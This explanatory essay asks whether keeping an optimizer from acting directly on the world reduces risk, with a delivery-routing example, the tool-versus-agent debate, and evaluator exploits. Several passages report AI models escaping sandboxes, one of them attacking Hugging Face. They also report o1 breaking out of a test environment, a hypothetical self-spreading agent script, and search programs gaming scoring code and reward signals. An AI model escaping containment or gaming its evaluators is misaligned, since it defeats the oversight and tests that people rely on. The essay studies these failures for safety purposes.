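# Does keeping an autonomous optimizer away from direct contact with the world reduce risk?

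## What it means to keep an optimizer away from the world

An optimizer is any process that searches among options for those that score highest on some measure. Examples include simple search programs, the training procedures that produce machine-learning models, and AI agents that look for a good plan. Under many proposals for making powerful AI safer, such a process can design, train or predict, but has no means of acting directly on the world. People receive its finished output and decide what to do with it. These proposals assume that a confined optimizer is less dangerous than the same optimizer acting freely.

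The idea is old for AI safety. The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* examined "Oracle AI", a system that acts only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges even with that restriction. Several groups rely on some version of the idea today. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Builders of automated research systems, in which AI agents write code and run experiments, cite confinement as a safeguard. The ethics statement of *AIM* (2026) lists isolated test environments and the fact that nobody deploys the generated solutions, but adds that consequential uses would still need human review. AI developers also rely on confinement when they keep a strong model for internal use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI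 models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported a debate inside both companies about keeping future models internal, and quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who said that doing so "doesn't make it safe".

### A search program that never drives a van

Suppose a delivery company wants better software for planning its vans' routes. It sets up a search program that writes candidate routing programs, tests each one in a simulator and keeps the best. The search program never controls a van. When the search ends, an engineer looks over the top candidate and installs it at the depot, where every morning it assigns parcels to vans and puts the stops in order.

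The search program is the optimizer here. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word for systems that search internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The paper gives a bottle cap as a counterexample. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

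The upstream pipeline is the stage at which people or programs design, train and test something before its use in the world. In the example, it includes everything that happens before installation. The pipeline produces an artifact, which is the routing program in the example and in other cases a trained model, a design, a plan or a prediction. The simulator is the evaluator, the test or scoring program that gives the optimizer a measure of how good a candidate is. *From Search to Signal* (2026) describes the usual evaluator, which runs the candidate under a fixed protocol on a set of problem cases and reduces its performance to one number.

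*How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a close counterpart of the example in a Polish warehouse. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and revise programs, to improve its existing algorithm for planning order-picking tours across more than 17,700 storage locations. AlphaEvolve generated variants of the algorithm, and an evaluator scored each one on 60 tours by average distance per pick, with penalties for overloading a forklift, missing an order, assigning the same box twice, passing over older orders or computing for too long. The winning program improved routing efficiency by 10.4% over the previous best and now runs in production. Human operators drive the forklifts, and AlphaEvolve has no part in the daily work.

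The last term, direct contact, means sending actions into the world, or receiving their results, with no person or test in between. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses "directness of impact" for the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without human mediation. Direct contact extends that notion to include the results the system receives.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a distinction that explains most of why someone might expect a lack of contact with the world to reduce risk. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and throw it away, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as a missile's guidance system, gets one path through the world, so every decision along the way matters. The search program for routing software does selection. It can produce ten thousand terrible routing programs without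 delaying a parcel, because they all fail inside the simulator. If a program learned by dispatching real vans, each mistake would affect real deliveries.

The benefit depends on the simulator, though, because the confined optimizer is guided by the evaluator's scores instead of real-world results. Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* that the standard test cases for routing software are far from real deliveries. Many use stylized maps, fixed demand and a single fixed objective, and leave out changing traffic, breakdowns and orders that come in while the vans are out. FM Logistic ran into the same gap, according to Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’*. The company found that route length could not be its only measure and that some of the "best" results did not suit a live warehouse,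 so its staff had to spell out rules and constraints in detail.

### No action, no feedback, no reach

"Isolated" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them. *No action* means the optimizer cannot put its outputs into effect. *No feedback* means it never receives the results of its outputs once they are in use. *No reach* means it has no technical connection to outside systems, whatever its permissions. The delivery company could impose any one of these restrictions without the others.

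| How the company runs its search program | Can it act? | Does it receive results? | Can it reach outside systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer installs the winner; no records return; the computer has no network | No | No | No |
| The same, but staff load last month's delivery records into each new search from a memory stick | No | Yes | No |
| The winner installs itself at the depot every night; no records return | Yes | No | Only the depot |
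| An engineer installs the winner; the search computer is online to download maps | No | No | Yes |

If the employee who carries the memory stick between the vans and the search program never examines the records, that employee filters nothing. The program can therefore receive a steady supply of feedback even with an air gap (the absence of any network link).

Real pipelines also mix the three, sometimes within one system. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system in which AI agents search for solutions to open problems in mathematics, physics and engineering. The local containers where they search have no network connection. In the system's autonomous mode, however, the agent that picks a problem from the literature and the agent that audits the scoring program both work online. After each operator-led session, Ganesan also added a table of measured results to the task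 notes by hand, and this was the main way one session built on the last. Saying only that the system "runs in a sandbox" would therefore tell a reader little about what flows in and out of it.

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose is cut off from the world in only one direction. Its outputs may be used once they pass a safety check, but its training uses no information about what happens afterwards.

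### Four routes that remain

Even the strictest arrangement in the table lets something out, because a pipeline that delivers nothing is useless. A confined optimizer can still affect the world through four routes.

People may carry out an isolated optimizer's plans. In August 2023 the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, adopted new bus routes from AlphaRoute, a company that uses computer algorithms to map courses and stops, according to PBS. The software planned the routes, and people drove the buses. On the first day of school the last child got home at 10 p.m., according to Government Technology, and the district then cancelled more than a week of classes. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* (2024) traces some of the errors. AlphaRoute asked how many seconds to allow per stop, a district employee wrote back "60?", and the company planned with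 30. The design left out thousands of students' stops, including those for almost two entire schools. Staff who warned about the routes said that managers ignored them. A shortage of drivers and a simultaneous change of school hours also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the harm the routing software caused. But people were involved at every stage between the design and the buses, several of them knew of the trouble, and the plan still went ahead.

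Artifacts may also act by themselves. Once the engineer has installed the routing program, it directs vans every day without the search program and, on most days, without anyone reading its decisions. It is in direct contact with the world even though the search program that designed it is not. It may also be an optimizer itself, since it searches each morning for a short set of routes. Hubinger and colleagues treat the general case, in which a training procedure produces a model that itself runs a search. They warn that safety properties of the training procedure may not carry over to such a model. Confinement is one such property, since locking up the search program does not lock up the routing program. Inspection helps where people can read the artifact. FM Logistic's winning algorithm is a set of rules that warehouse staff can review and adjust, whereas nobody can review and adjust a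 large neural network in this way.

An optimizer that has no permission to act can still change the data it later works from, through the artifacts it produces. Suppose the first routing program avoids a certain bridge because the simulator listed it as slow. The vans stop crossing the bridge, so the delivery records contain no new crossing times, and the next search starts from the same outdated figure. Or the vans crowd onto a side street and slow it down, so the next search uses data on traffic that the first program caused.

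Finally, the isolation may fail. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people at the company still decide whether to deploy a system, so the rule of no action was formally in force. The company shut down the container service it used for training, restored it with heavier restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. These measures did not prevent another escape, which Kahn (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

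The three kinds of isolation affect these routes to different degrees. Withholding feedback from the optimizer closes the route through returned data, if the company really enforces it. Denying it reach makes an escape harder. Banning it from acting does not stop people from following a bad plan or an installed program from running. The pipeline is built to provide those last two routes, so a designer can narrow them with checks but cannot close them and still have a product.

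### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Isolation reduces risk if an optimizer is less dangerous without direct contact with the world than the same optimizer, at the same level of capability, would be with it. It is easy to accidentally compare optimizers that also differ in capability. A simple, confined search program is safer than a highly capable agent that controls a fleet, but much of that difference may come from the agent's capability. A company that feels safe because its optimizer is isolated may also go on to build a stronger one, and it has then changed both isolation and capability.

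*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades an AI agent's efficacy, its power to change things that matter, from E.0 to E.5. A "mediated" agent, which can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries, gets one grade lower than a physically acting agent of equal impact. But each step up in impact, from constrained to intermediate to comprehensive, adds one grade. A mediated agent with comprehensive impact therefore gets E.4, the same grade as a physical agent with intermediate impact. The paper stresses that these grades are rough judgments made in advance, and nobody has measured the steps between them. If they are even approximately right, raising a mediated agent's impact by one level cancels the whole benefit of mediation.

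The two arrangements being compared should also do the same work. A search program whose output nobody installs is safe but useless, so the comparison should be between two ways of routing the vans.

Harm then needs counting in both of its parts, how likely it is and how large. In symbols, the expected harm of an arrangement is

$$E[H] = \sum_i p_i\, h_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $h_i$ the size of the harm in it. The claim under test is that $E[H]$ is lower without contact, once the sum includes all four routes.

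People tend to overlook the size of a possible failure, which can be large because an artifact is easy to copy. Suppose a company has 200 depots, and any given routing design has a 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If each depot gets its own independent design, about four depots fail on average, and a failure of all 200 is practically impossible. If every depot gets the same design, the average is still four, but there is a 98% chance that none fail and a 2% chance that all 200 fail at once. Whether that matters depends on how harm adds up. Neighbouring depots can cover for four scattered failures, but if all 200 fail, no depot is left to cover. If harm grows with the square of the number of depots that fail together, the expected harm is about 20 units with separate designs and 800 with the shared one.

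A single program in direct control of all 200 depots would concentrate the risk, just as copying one design to all of them would. But copying comes naturally to a pipeline built to hand over a finished design, and FM Logistic is already looking at using its new algorithm in other facilities. Schreiner (2023) reported for the Associated Press that AlphaRoute had run into problems like Louisville's in two Ohio cities the year before, though that may reflect the vendor's way of working more than any one flaw in its software.

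The harm also depends on how long a flaw goes uncorrected, and contact with the world can shorten that time. A dispatching program with live reports receives news of a blocked road within minutes. The confined search program receives it with the next batch of records, if at all, and every depot keeps repeating the same mistake until an engineer intervenes.

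## Plans and answers that people carry out

The oldest way to keep an optimizer from acting is to have it report to a person, who decides what to do. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was working on how to give an AI goals so safe that people could let it act on them freely, and Karnofsky asked why the AI had to act at all.

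### A tool stops at the report

The argument, which also circulated on its own as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with Google Maps. The program considers possible routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can change the settings, pick another road or ignore the answer. Karnofsky calls such software a *tool* and describes it in two steps:

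1. Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, given the data set D.
2. Summarize the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions would also score well.

An *agent* has the same step 1, but its step 2 is to execute A. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of step 2 to write.

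Much of the earlier discussion of "Oracle AI" pictured a hostile AI that was locked in a box and might search for words that would get it released. Karnofsky's tool, by contrast, stops searching once it has ranked the options. A fixed routine then displays the result, so no part of the program chooses what to display based on what users would do after seeing it. The tool may misread a question and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

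A tool that needs more data can recommend in its report what to collect instead of collecting it. Developers who want its help in building a successor can limit that process to a set number of rounds. They can also loosen the restriction on the tool gradually. In a later exchange, Karnofsky described a program that prints a plan and answers questions about the plan's effects. People adjust the program until the plans look safe, carry them out by other means, and automate more only after many plans have turned out well. This would let them test a goal before any machine pursues it. Karnofsky reported that the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and accepted that the institute had not addressed the point clearly in writing.

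### Development as a set of bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied the same separation to all of AI development. Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" are many systems that each perform a bounded task, including the task of developing new systems. The main example is a translator, which turns one text into another and is then finished. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry might help it translate better, but developers who optimize it for quality and efficiency will push it to use that knowledge only for translating, because any other use wastes computation. On this view, strong optimization narrows what a system does.

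The translator also doesn't need to contain the systems that built it. Developers can use enormous resources to build a stable product, then test it at length before anyone uses it. Drexler thinks basic AI research could therefore run fast with little supervision, while people concentrate on the products that interact with the world.

Planning fits the same pattern. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering service, one component discusses with the client what to build, another turns the discussion into technical specifications, and a third generates, simulates and scores designs. No component's job is to improve itself or steer the world. Drexler adds that human oversight doesn't slow such a service down, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything.

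Drexler also gives a precise answer to the worry that an AI adviser would manipulate its clients. Let $V(a)$ be the value of the outcome if the client follows plan $a$, and $q(m)$ the probability that the client follows it after reading message $m$. Count doing nothing as zero. Developers could score the adviser in either of two ways:

$$\text{by results: } q(m)\,V(a) \qquad\qquad \text{by results if followed: } V(a)$$

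Suppose a sound plan is worth 10, and clients who read a frank account of its risks accept it half the time. A weaker plan is worth 8, and clients who read a soothing account of it accept it 90% of the time. An adviser scored on expected results does better with the weaker plan, 7.2 to 5. If each plan is instead scored on the results it would have if followed, the sound plan wins, 10 to 8. The adviser then gains nothing by manipulating clients, because the chance of acceptance no longer affects the score. (Predictors that are never rewarded for consequences apply a related idea to forecasts.) Drexler concedes that competition may undermine this approach. If developers succeed by selling the advice that clients like best, they are again rewarding acceptance.

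### What the separation removes

A planner connected to email, payments and file storage can take a hundred steps while a person reads about the first. If step 3 rests on a mistake, the next 97 steps build on it. If the same planner can only write reports, the mistake stays in the text until someone acts on it.

A connected planner also has to deal with obstacles it meets while working. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Without the means to act, the model could at most have reported the fault or proposed the breakout, and someone could have rejected the proposal.

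Some steps cannot be undone, such as deleting an archive or messaging every customer. If the optimizer only reports a plan, a person has a chance to review such a step before taking it.

These reductions in risk hold whether or not the planner has good goals, as long as somebody reads the plan. If the user pastes it straight into software that executes it, all three dangers return, even though the planner still can't act.

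### A chosen plan brings its effects with it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argues that the English phrase "just make suggestions" hides the hard parts of the design.

A planner's answer depends on how it searches as well as on its stated goal. No planner can examine every plan for curing a disease, so it needs shortcuts, and these make some plans easier to find than others. Yudkowsky compares the problem to Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdoes people at such problems has to use methods that people don't have.

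The report is therefore hard to write. Ask the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, and the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Ask why a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, and the reader can't confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as described. (A laboratory could make the protein and test it, so a plan can be checkable even when the reasoning behind it is not.)

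Users will then ask for plans they can understand. To provide them, developers need a measure of understanding, such as how closely the user's beliefs about the plan match its real consequences, and the program has to choose explanations that score well on it. Step 2 then becomes a search over effects on the reader, which Karnofsky's fixed display routine was supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

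Karnofsky replied that this difficulty is common in ordinary software. Nobody could follow a dump of Google Maps' calculations, yet drivers can get what they need from the map it draws. Yudkowsky countered with the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning system blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for explaining them, but neither he nor Yudkowsky checked.

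Drexler's scoring rule would remove much of the incentive to mislead. It doesn't change the more basic point that the planner has already picked this plan out of a vast number for its effects. A person who follows the plan brings about those effects, including any that the score left out. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky declined "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents, and in the reply he admitted that he had made little progress on saying exactly what human approval gains.

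### A plan for freeing storage

An honest report of a plan's effects can also leave out one that matters to people. In Yudkowsky's example, a plan frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A planner with no information that people value music has no reason to list the loss, and a report that listed every effect would be too long for anyone to finish.

Suppose the delivery company from the previous section asks a planner for the cheapest way to free 40 terabytes. The report proposes three steps:

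1. Compress last year's delivery logs (12 terabytes).
2. Delete files that nobody has opened for 18 months (20 terabytes).
3. Keep backups for 7 days instead of 90 (8 terabytes).

The report adds that the plan costs nothing and won't affect daily operations. All of this is true, and each step is ordinary housekeeping. But the unopened files include the vans' brake-inspection records, which people open only after a crash. Step 2 deletes them, and step 3 ensures that no copy exists a week later.

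To notice the problem, a reader would need to know that the unopened files include the inspection records, that these go unopened because they matter only after an accident, that the only other copy is in the backups, and that a crash investigation may begin months after the backups expire. The workshop manager probably knows the first two facts and the computer department the other two, so a reviewer from either side could read the whole plan carefully and approve it.

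A report that listed every irreversible step, with a sample of the files affected, could help the reader more, because it would put a brake-inspection form in front of someone who might recognize it. Drexler suggests training models on the large written record of what people approve and disapprove of, and using them to flag options with predictably bad side effects. Such a model might well flag the safety records. A more capable system can therefore warn its readers better, if its developers have optimized it to do so.

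### The paperclip script

The planner in the storage example is simply ignorant, but *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) describes a planner whose answer is dangerous because it is good. The story is about an imaginary language model that has no memory between queries, has no drive to improve itself, and can do perhaps ten seconds' worth of human thought per query.

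A model that only answers questions can still give a user an agent. For example, a user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model returns a script of fewer than ten lines for the user to run. The script requests a list of ideas from the model, requests code to implement each idea, and runs whatever code comes back. Once started, the script is an agent, because it acts repeatedly in pursuit of a stated goal.

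Veedrac gives the story two endings. In the one that actually happens, the user reads the script, doesn't like running unspecified code, and takes the original advice. In the other, the user runs it. The script might crash, or place a dozen orders for paperclips. Or some of the programs it generates might track the time remaining, handle errors and rewrite the parent script, then spread to other machines through a login command saved on the user's computer. One branch starts to store its results in a database, becomes better coordinated than the rest and shuts them down. The underlying model is no smarter, but a lasting process around it now optimizes for paperclips.

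This can happen without a hidden motive, because training made the model good at finding effective answers, and an autonomous loop is an effective answer. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) makes the same point about planners in general. The best plan uses the controller's resources well, and the AI itself may be the most useful of them. Banning plans that call the model doesn't help much because, as Veedrac notes, the model can recommend a different model in its next answer.

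The story shows that knowing a planner can't act doesn't help us predict what its plan will do once someone runs it. It is a weaker argument that separation achieves little, because the user avoided the disaster by reading a few lines and seeing that the script would run code that did not exist yet. The user didn't need to foresee the database or the spread to other machines. Veedrac accepts that declining to run the code is easier without an agent, and would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get it run. The catastrophic ending also requires a great deal to go right for the script. In real systems, too, the outcome depends on the model's strength. A weak model's script crashes but a strong model's may work, so having someone read the script becomes more valuable as the model improves, while the reader's ability stays the same.

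### When review becomes a formality

Readers do best when checking a result is easier than finding it. Anyone can add up the distances on a proposed delivery route, for example, but readers of a five-year business strategy have to trust either the reasoning or the source. A commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* saw the greatest danger in big, complicated plans that people follow without understanding why. The commenter also thought an AI would need somewhat more intelligence to take over the world through such plans than by acting directly, which is a modest point in favour of separation.

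Human review also limits how fast a company gets plans. If a planner needs an hour to write a plan and a person needs an hour to review it, the company gets a plan every two hours. If the planner needs only a minute, the cycle takes 61 minutes, and review takes up 98% of that time. However fast the planner becomes, output stays below twice the original rate, so managers who want more plans than that can only cut the review.

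Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, collects cases in which human checking wore thin:

- Drivers follow satellite navigation so faithfully that the directions themselves reshape traffic, and routes chosen to suit each driver separately can make an area worse for everyone. Karnofsky's model tool thus has large effects on the world, although every driver is free to ignore it.
- There are signs that operational pressure has been turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps.
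- When OpenAI used human ratings to train GPT-3 and GPT-4, the raters easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong, or that lay outside their own knowledge.

Gwern's most detailed case is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the person chose among them, and the person's choices still helped a great deal. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human role shrank mostly to preparing openings.

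In chess, however, the program's goal of winning is exactly what its human partner wants, so the person can contribute only skill at chess, which stops helping once the program is good enough. The workshop manager who recognizes a brake-inspection form contributes knowledge of what the company must not lose. A planner could lack that knowledge even if it were far better than the manager at planning. Review that draws on such knowledge stays useful for longer, but only if the right person does it, has time for it and can stop the plan. The Louisville staff who warned about the bus routes said they had no power to stop the plan.

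### Whether competition leaves room for tools

Gwern mainly argues that tools will lose to agents anyway, both economically and in intelligence. Customers of a mapping service want to reach their destination, and good directions are a substitute for that. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the new system the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". If Anyone Builds It likewise holds that laboratories make their AIs more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

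The change from answering to acting can happen without anyone deciding on it. A system administrator commented on Karnofsky's post that people in that job usually write a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. This is very close to the gradual automation Karnofsky recommended. The administrator added that learning to do this safely took long experience and many errors, and that surprises still happen.

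Gwern argues that the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can always imitate a tool by not acting. Agents can also choose what to learn from. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a computer. So do most of the "actions" on Gwern's long list, such as deciding which part of an input to attend to, which examples to train on or how to design the network, and a confined optimizer can do all of them. The restriction that Karnofsky and Drexler propose reduces intelligence only where learning requires trying things out in the world, as in adaptive experiments. Gwern's technical argument is strong against a purely passive predictor, but much weaker against an upstream pipeline that searches extensively and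 then hands its plan to a person.

The economic argument is better supported, but it concerns whether people will keep the separation, not whether it works while they do. Karnofsky had already drawn this distinction, arguing that if people racing for power would launch unsafe agents, the remedy is security measures that stop them. Still, a company that expects its rivals to deploy agents can't assume the world is safer because its own planner only writes reports. The reports may even add to the danger later. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that planning tools built up in the meantime would act as an accelerant once agents arrive.

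Drexler expects competition to push people to give up control of fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a delay means losing. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but usually allow time to think, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options. A strategy approved in advance can include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. Drexler's forecast that senior decision-makers will keep their authority seems plausible for the choice of a strategy. It applies less clearly to the thousands of medium-sized decisions needed to carry the strategy out, which a busy organization would automate first.

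### Separate proposers, critics and executors

Drexler later proposed an "open agency" model, in which people no longer carry out every action themselves and the work is divided among roles. Generative models propose many different plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics compare the rest and help people choose. Task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small increments, within a budget and schedule, while separate monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. The model is meant for work like building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for narrow jobs with fast decisions, such as driving a car.

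This arrangement partly answers several of the objections. The plan has to be written out so that other components can act on it, and critics have good reason to reject a badly explained one. Critics with different knowledge could catch the brake-inspection records that a single reader would miss. Veedrac's script, which had no limits on time or money, would have them here. Because AI systems carry out the plan, the arrangement also loses less speed relative to its competitors. But those systems are in direct contact with the world, so whatever safety remains comes from dividing the roles and keeping each step small.

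How well this division works depends on how independent the critics are. Drexler points out that the scheme describes roles, not systems, so one large model could fill all of them. Suppose each of three critics misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If they err independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three miss it about one time in ten. Drexler's 2019 report argues that deliberate collusion among such systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt, but critics with a shared blind spot can miss the same flaw without colluding.

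Even independent critics can miss a flawed plan if they review enough of them. If the proposers produce a thousand plans with that flaw, about one will get past all three critics. It may well look better than the sound plans, because a plan that ignores a problem looks easier to carry out than one that deals with it. Automated search programs have the same difficulty with the tests that score them, and they produce thousands of candidates per run.

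## How automated search exploits the test it is given

A search program can test more candidates overnight than a team of reviewers could read in a year, and the delivery company installs whichever scores highest in its simulator. Bad candidates that fail in the simulator do no harm, but others can score high through luck or a loophole in the test. Both become more likely as the search tries more candidates.

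### Luck and loopholes

Suppose that every candidate is exactly as good as the software the company already uses, so its true improvement is zero. The simulator tests each one on a random sample of delivery days, which scatters the scores around zero with a standard deviation of 1 (say, one percentage point of mileage saved). If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best score $M_n$ among $n$ candidates lies below $x$ only when all $n$ scores do. Hence

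$$P(M_n \le x) = \Phi(x)^n, \qquad E[M_n] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The integral comes to about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A search through a thousand worthless programs would therefore report a saving of about 3.2% that doesn't exist.

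Real candidates differ in quality, so searching can still find real improvements. If their true improvements also have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6, and on average half of that is real. The company can correct the inflated score with little extra work by scoring the winner once more, on days the search never used. The expected result of that test is the winner's true quality.

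A loophole survives such a retest if the retest has the same flaw. Suppose each bad candidate has a 1% chance of passing a check that it should fail. The probability that at least one of 100 bad candidates passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and with 1,000 candidates it is above 99.99%. This assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that one candidate's result carries no information about another's. If the candidates are near-copies of each other, they may all pass or fail together, and the probability stays near 1%. But most search programs build new candidates from their best earlier ones. If a candidate gains a little from a loophole, the program keeps it and tries variations on it, so the probability can climb well above 63%.

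Loopholes can also inflate a score far more than luck can. Testing 1,000 worthless candidates instead of 100 raises the best lucky score by only 0.7, but a program that skips all its work may appear fifty times faster.

### Evolved circuits

Researchers met this problem decades before language models. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He scored each candidate from a measurement on a real reconfigurable chip rather than a simulation (Thompson, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). After thousands of generations, a circuit did the job without a clock or external components (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). Some of its cells had no connection to the working part of the circuit, yet holding them at a fixed value made the circuit perform worse.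 The evolved circuit relied on physical side effects of the chip that no engineer had planned for.

Thompson's circuit did its task, but some of the circuits that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, evolved in 2002 did not. The two researchers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some high-scoring circuits generated no signal and instead picked up and amplified radio waves from a nearby computer. The score did not reflect their dependence on the computer because there was always one in the laboratory.

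Both experiments used real hardware, so contact with the world does not by itself prevent this kind of exploit. Each experiment scored its results on only one chip or in one laboratory, and evolution could use anything present there.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of similar surprises, many of which exposed bugs in the researchers' own code. In one, programs were scored on how well they matched target outputs stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all its rivals. The independence assumption failed because a single exploit passed every candidate. The accounts show that such surprises happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because researchers contributed them for being striking.

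### Fast kernels that skipped the work

Better evidence on how often this happens comes from GPU kernels, small programs that carry out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel problems, includes a slow reference program for each. A candidate kernel must match the reference program's outputs, and its score is how much faster it runs.

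In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models translate ordinary machine-learning code into CUDA kernels and an evolutionary search improves them. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, but outside analysts could not reproduce them. Sakana then admitted that its search had exploited a memory flaw in the code that scored the kernels, which let some of them escape the correctness check (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Before publishing the speedups, the company had thrown out some early results because the system reused answers from an earlier run of the reference program, so it already knew that its search could exploit flaws in the test.

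Sakana's researchers followed up with a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the search on 200 KernelBench problems and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 after they removed the more than 80 problems with known flaws. Not every inflated score came from a bad kernel. On one problem, multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix, a kernel ran 51 times faster than the reference mainly because the reference did a great deal of needless work. An engineer could still use that kernel, but the speedup exaggerates how clever it is.

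The KernelBench team lists the exploits it sees most often in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*:

- The candidate computes nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer.
- The candidate runs its work on one processing queue while the evaluator times another.
- The candidate includes a new kernel and never calls it, or just calls an existing library.

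In the leftover-answer case, the evaluator and the candidate share a computer's memory. A sandbox around the whole experiment keeps a candidate away from the outside world but leaves it in direct contact with the program that scores it. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that this problem is especially serious when the system under test can write and run code.

Some exploits can be caught because they produce speeds the hardware cannot reach. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is impossible. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) flags any kernel more than 10% faster than such a limit. This check doesn't require a list of known tricks, but it misses kernels that skip part of their work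 and still run no faster than the limit. The same study left out a KernelBench problem whose output is always zero, because models kept submitting kernels that just wrote zeros. It also found that once one attempt used an exploit, later attempts tended to inherit it.

The Stanford team reports that whenever it patches old exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It recommends that people inspect every high-scoring result.

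### How often a higher score brings no real gain

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by four researchers at the company Weco AI, measured how often searches improve the score and nothing else. In each search a language model proposed changes to a program, ran a public test and built on the best candidates for 100 steps. The researchers then applied a private test that the model never had access to. They used three models and two sets of problems:

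- For 43 kernel problems, the public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it.
- For 10 problems in scheduling, packing and similar tasks, the public score came from a limited set of cases and the private score from the full set.

The public score improved without any private improvement in 73.8% of the kernel searches and 46.8% of the others. More search widened the gap between public and private gains on kernel tasks. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

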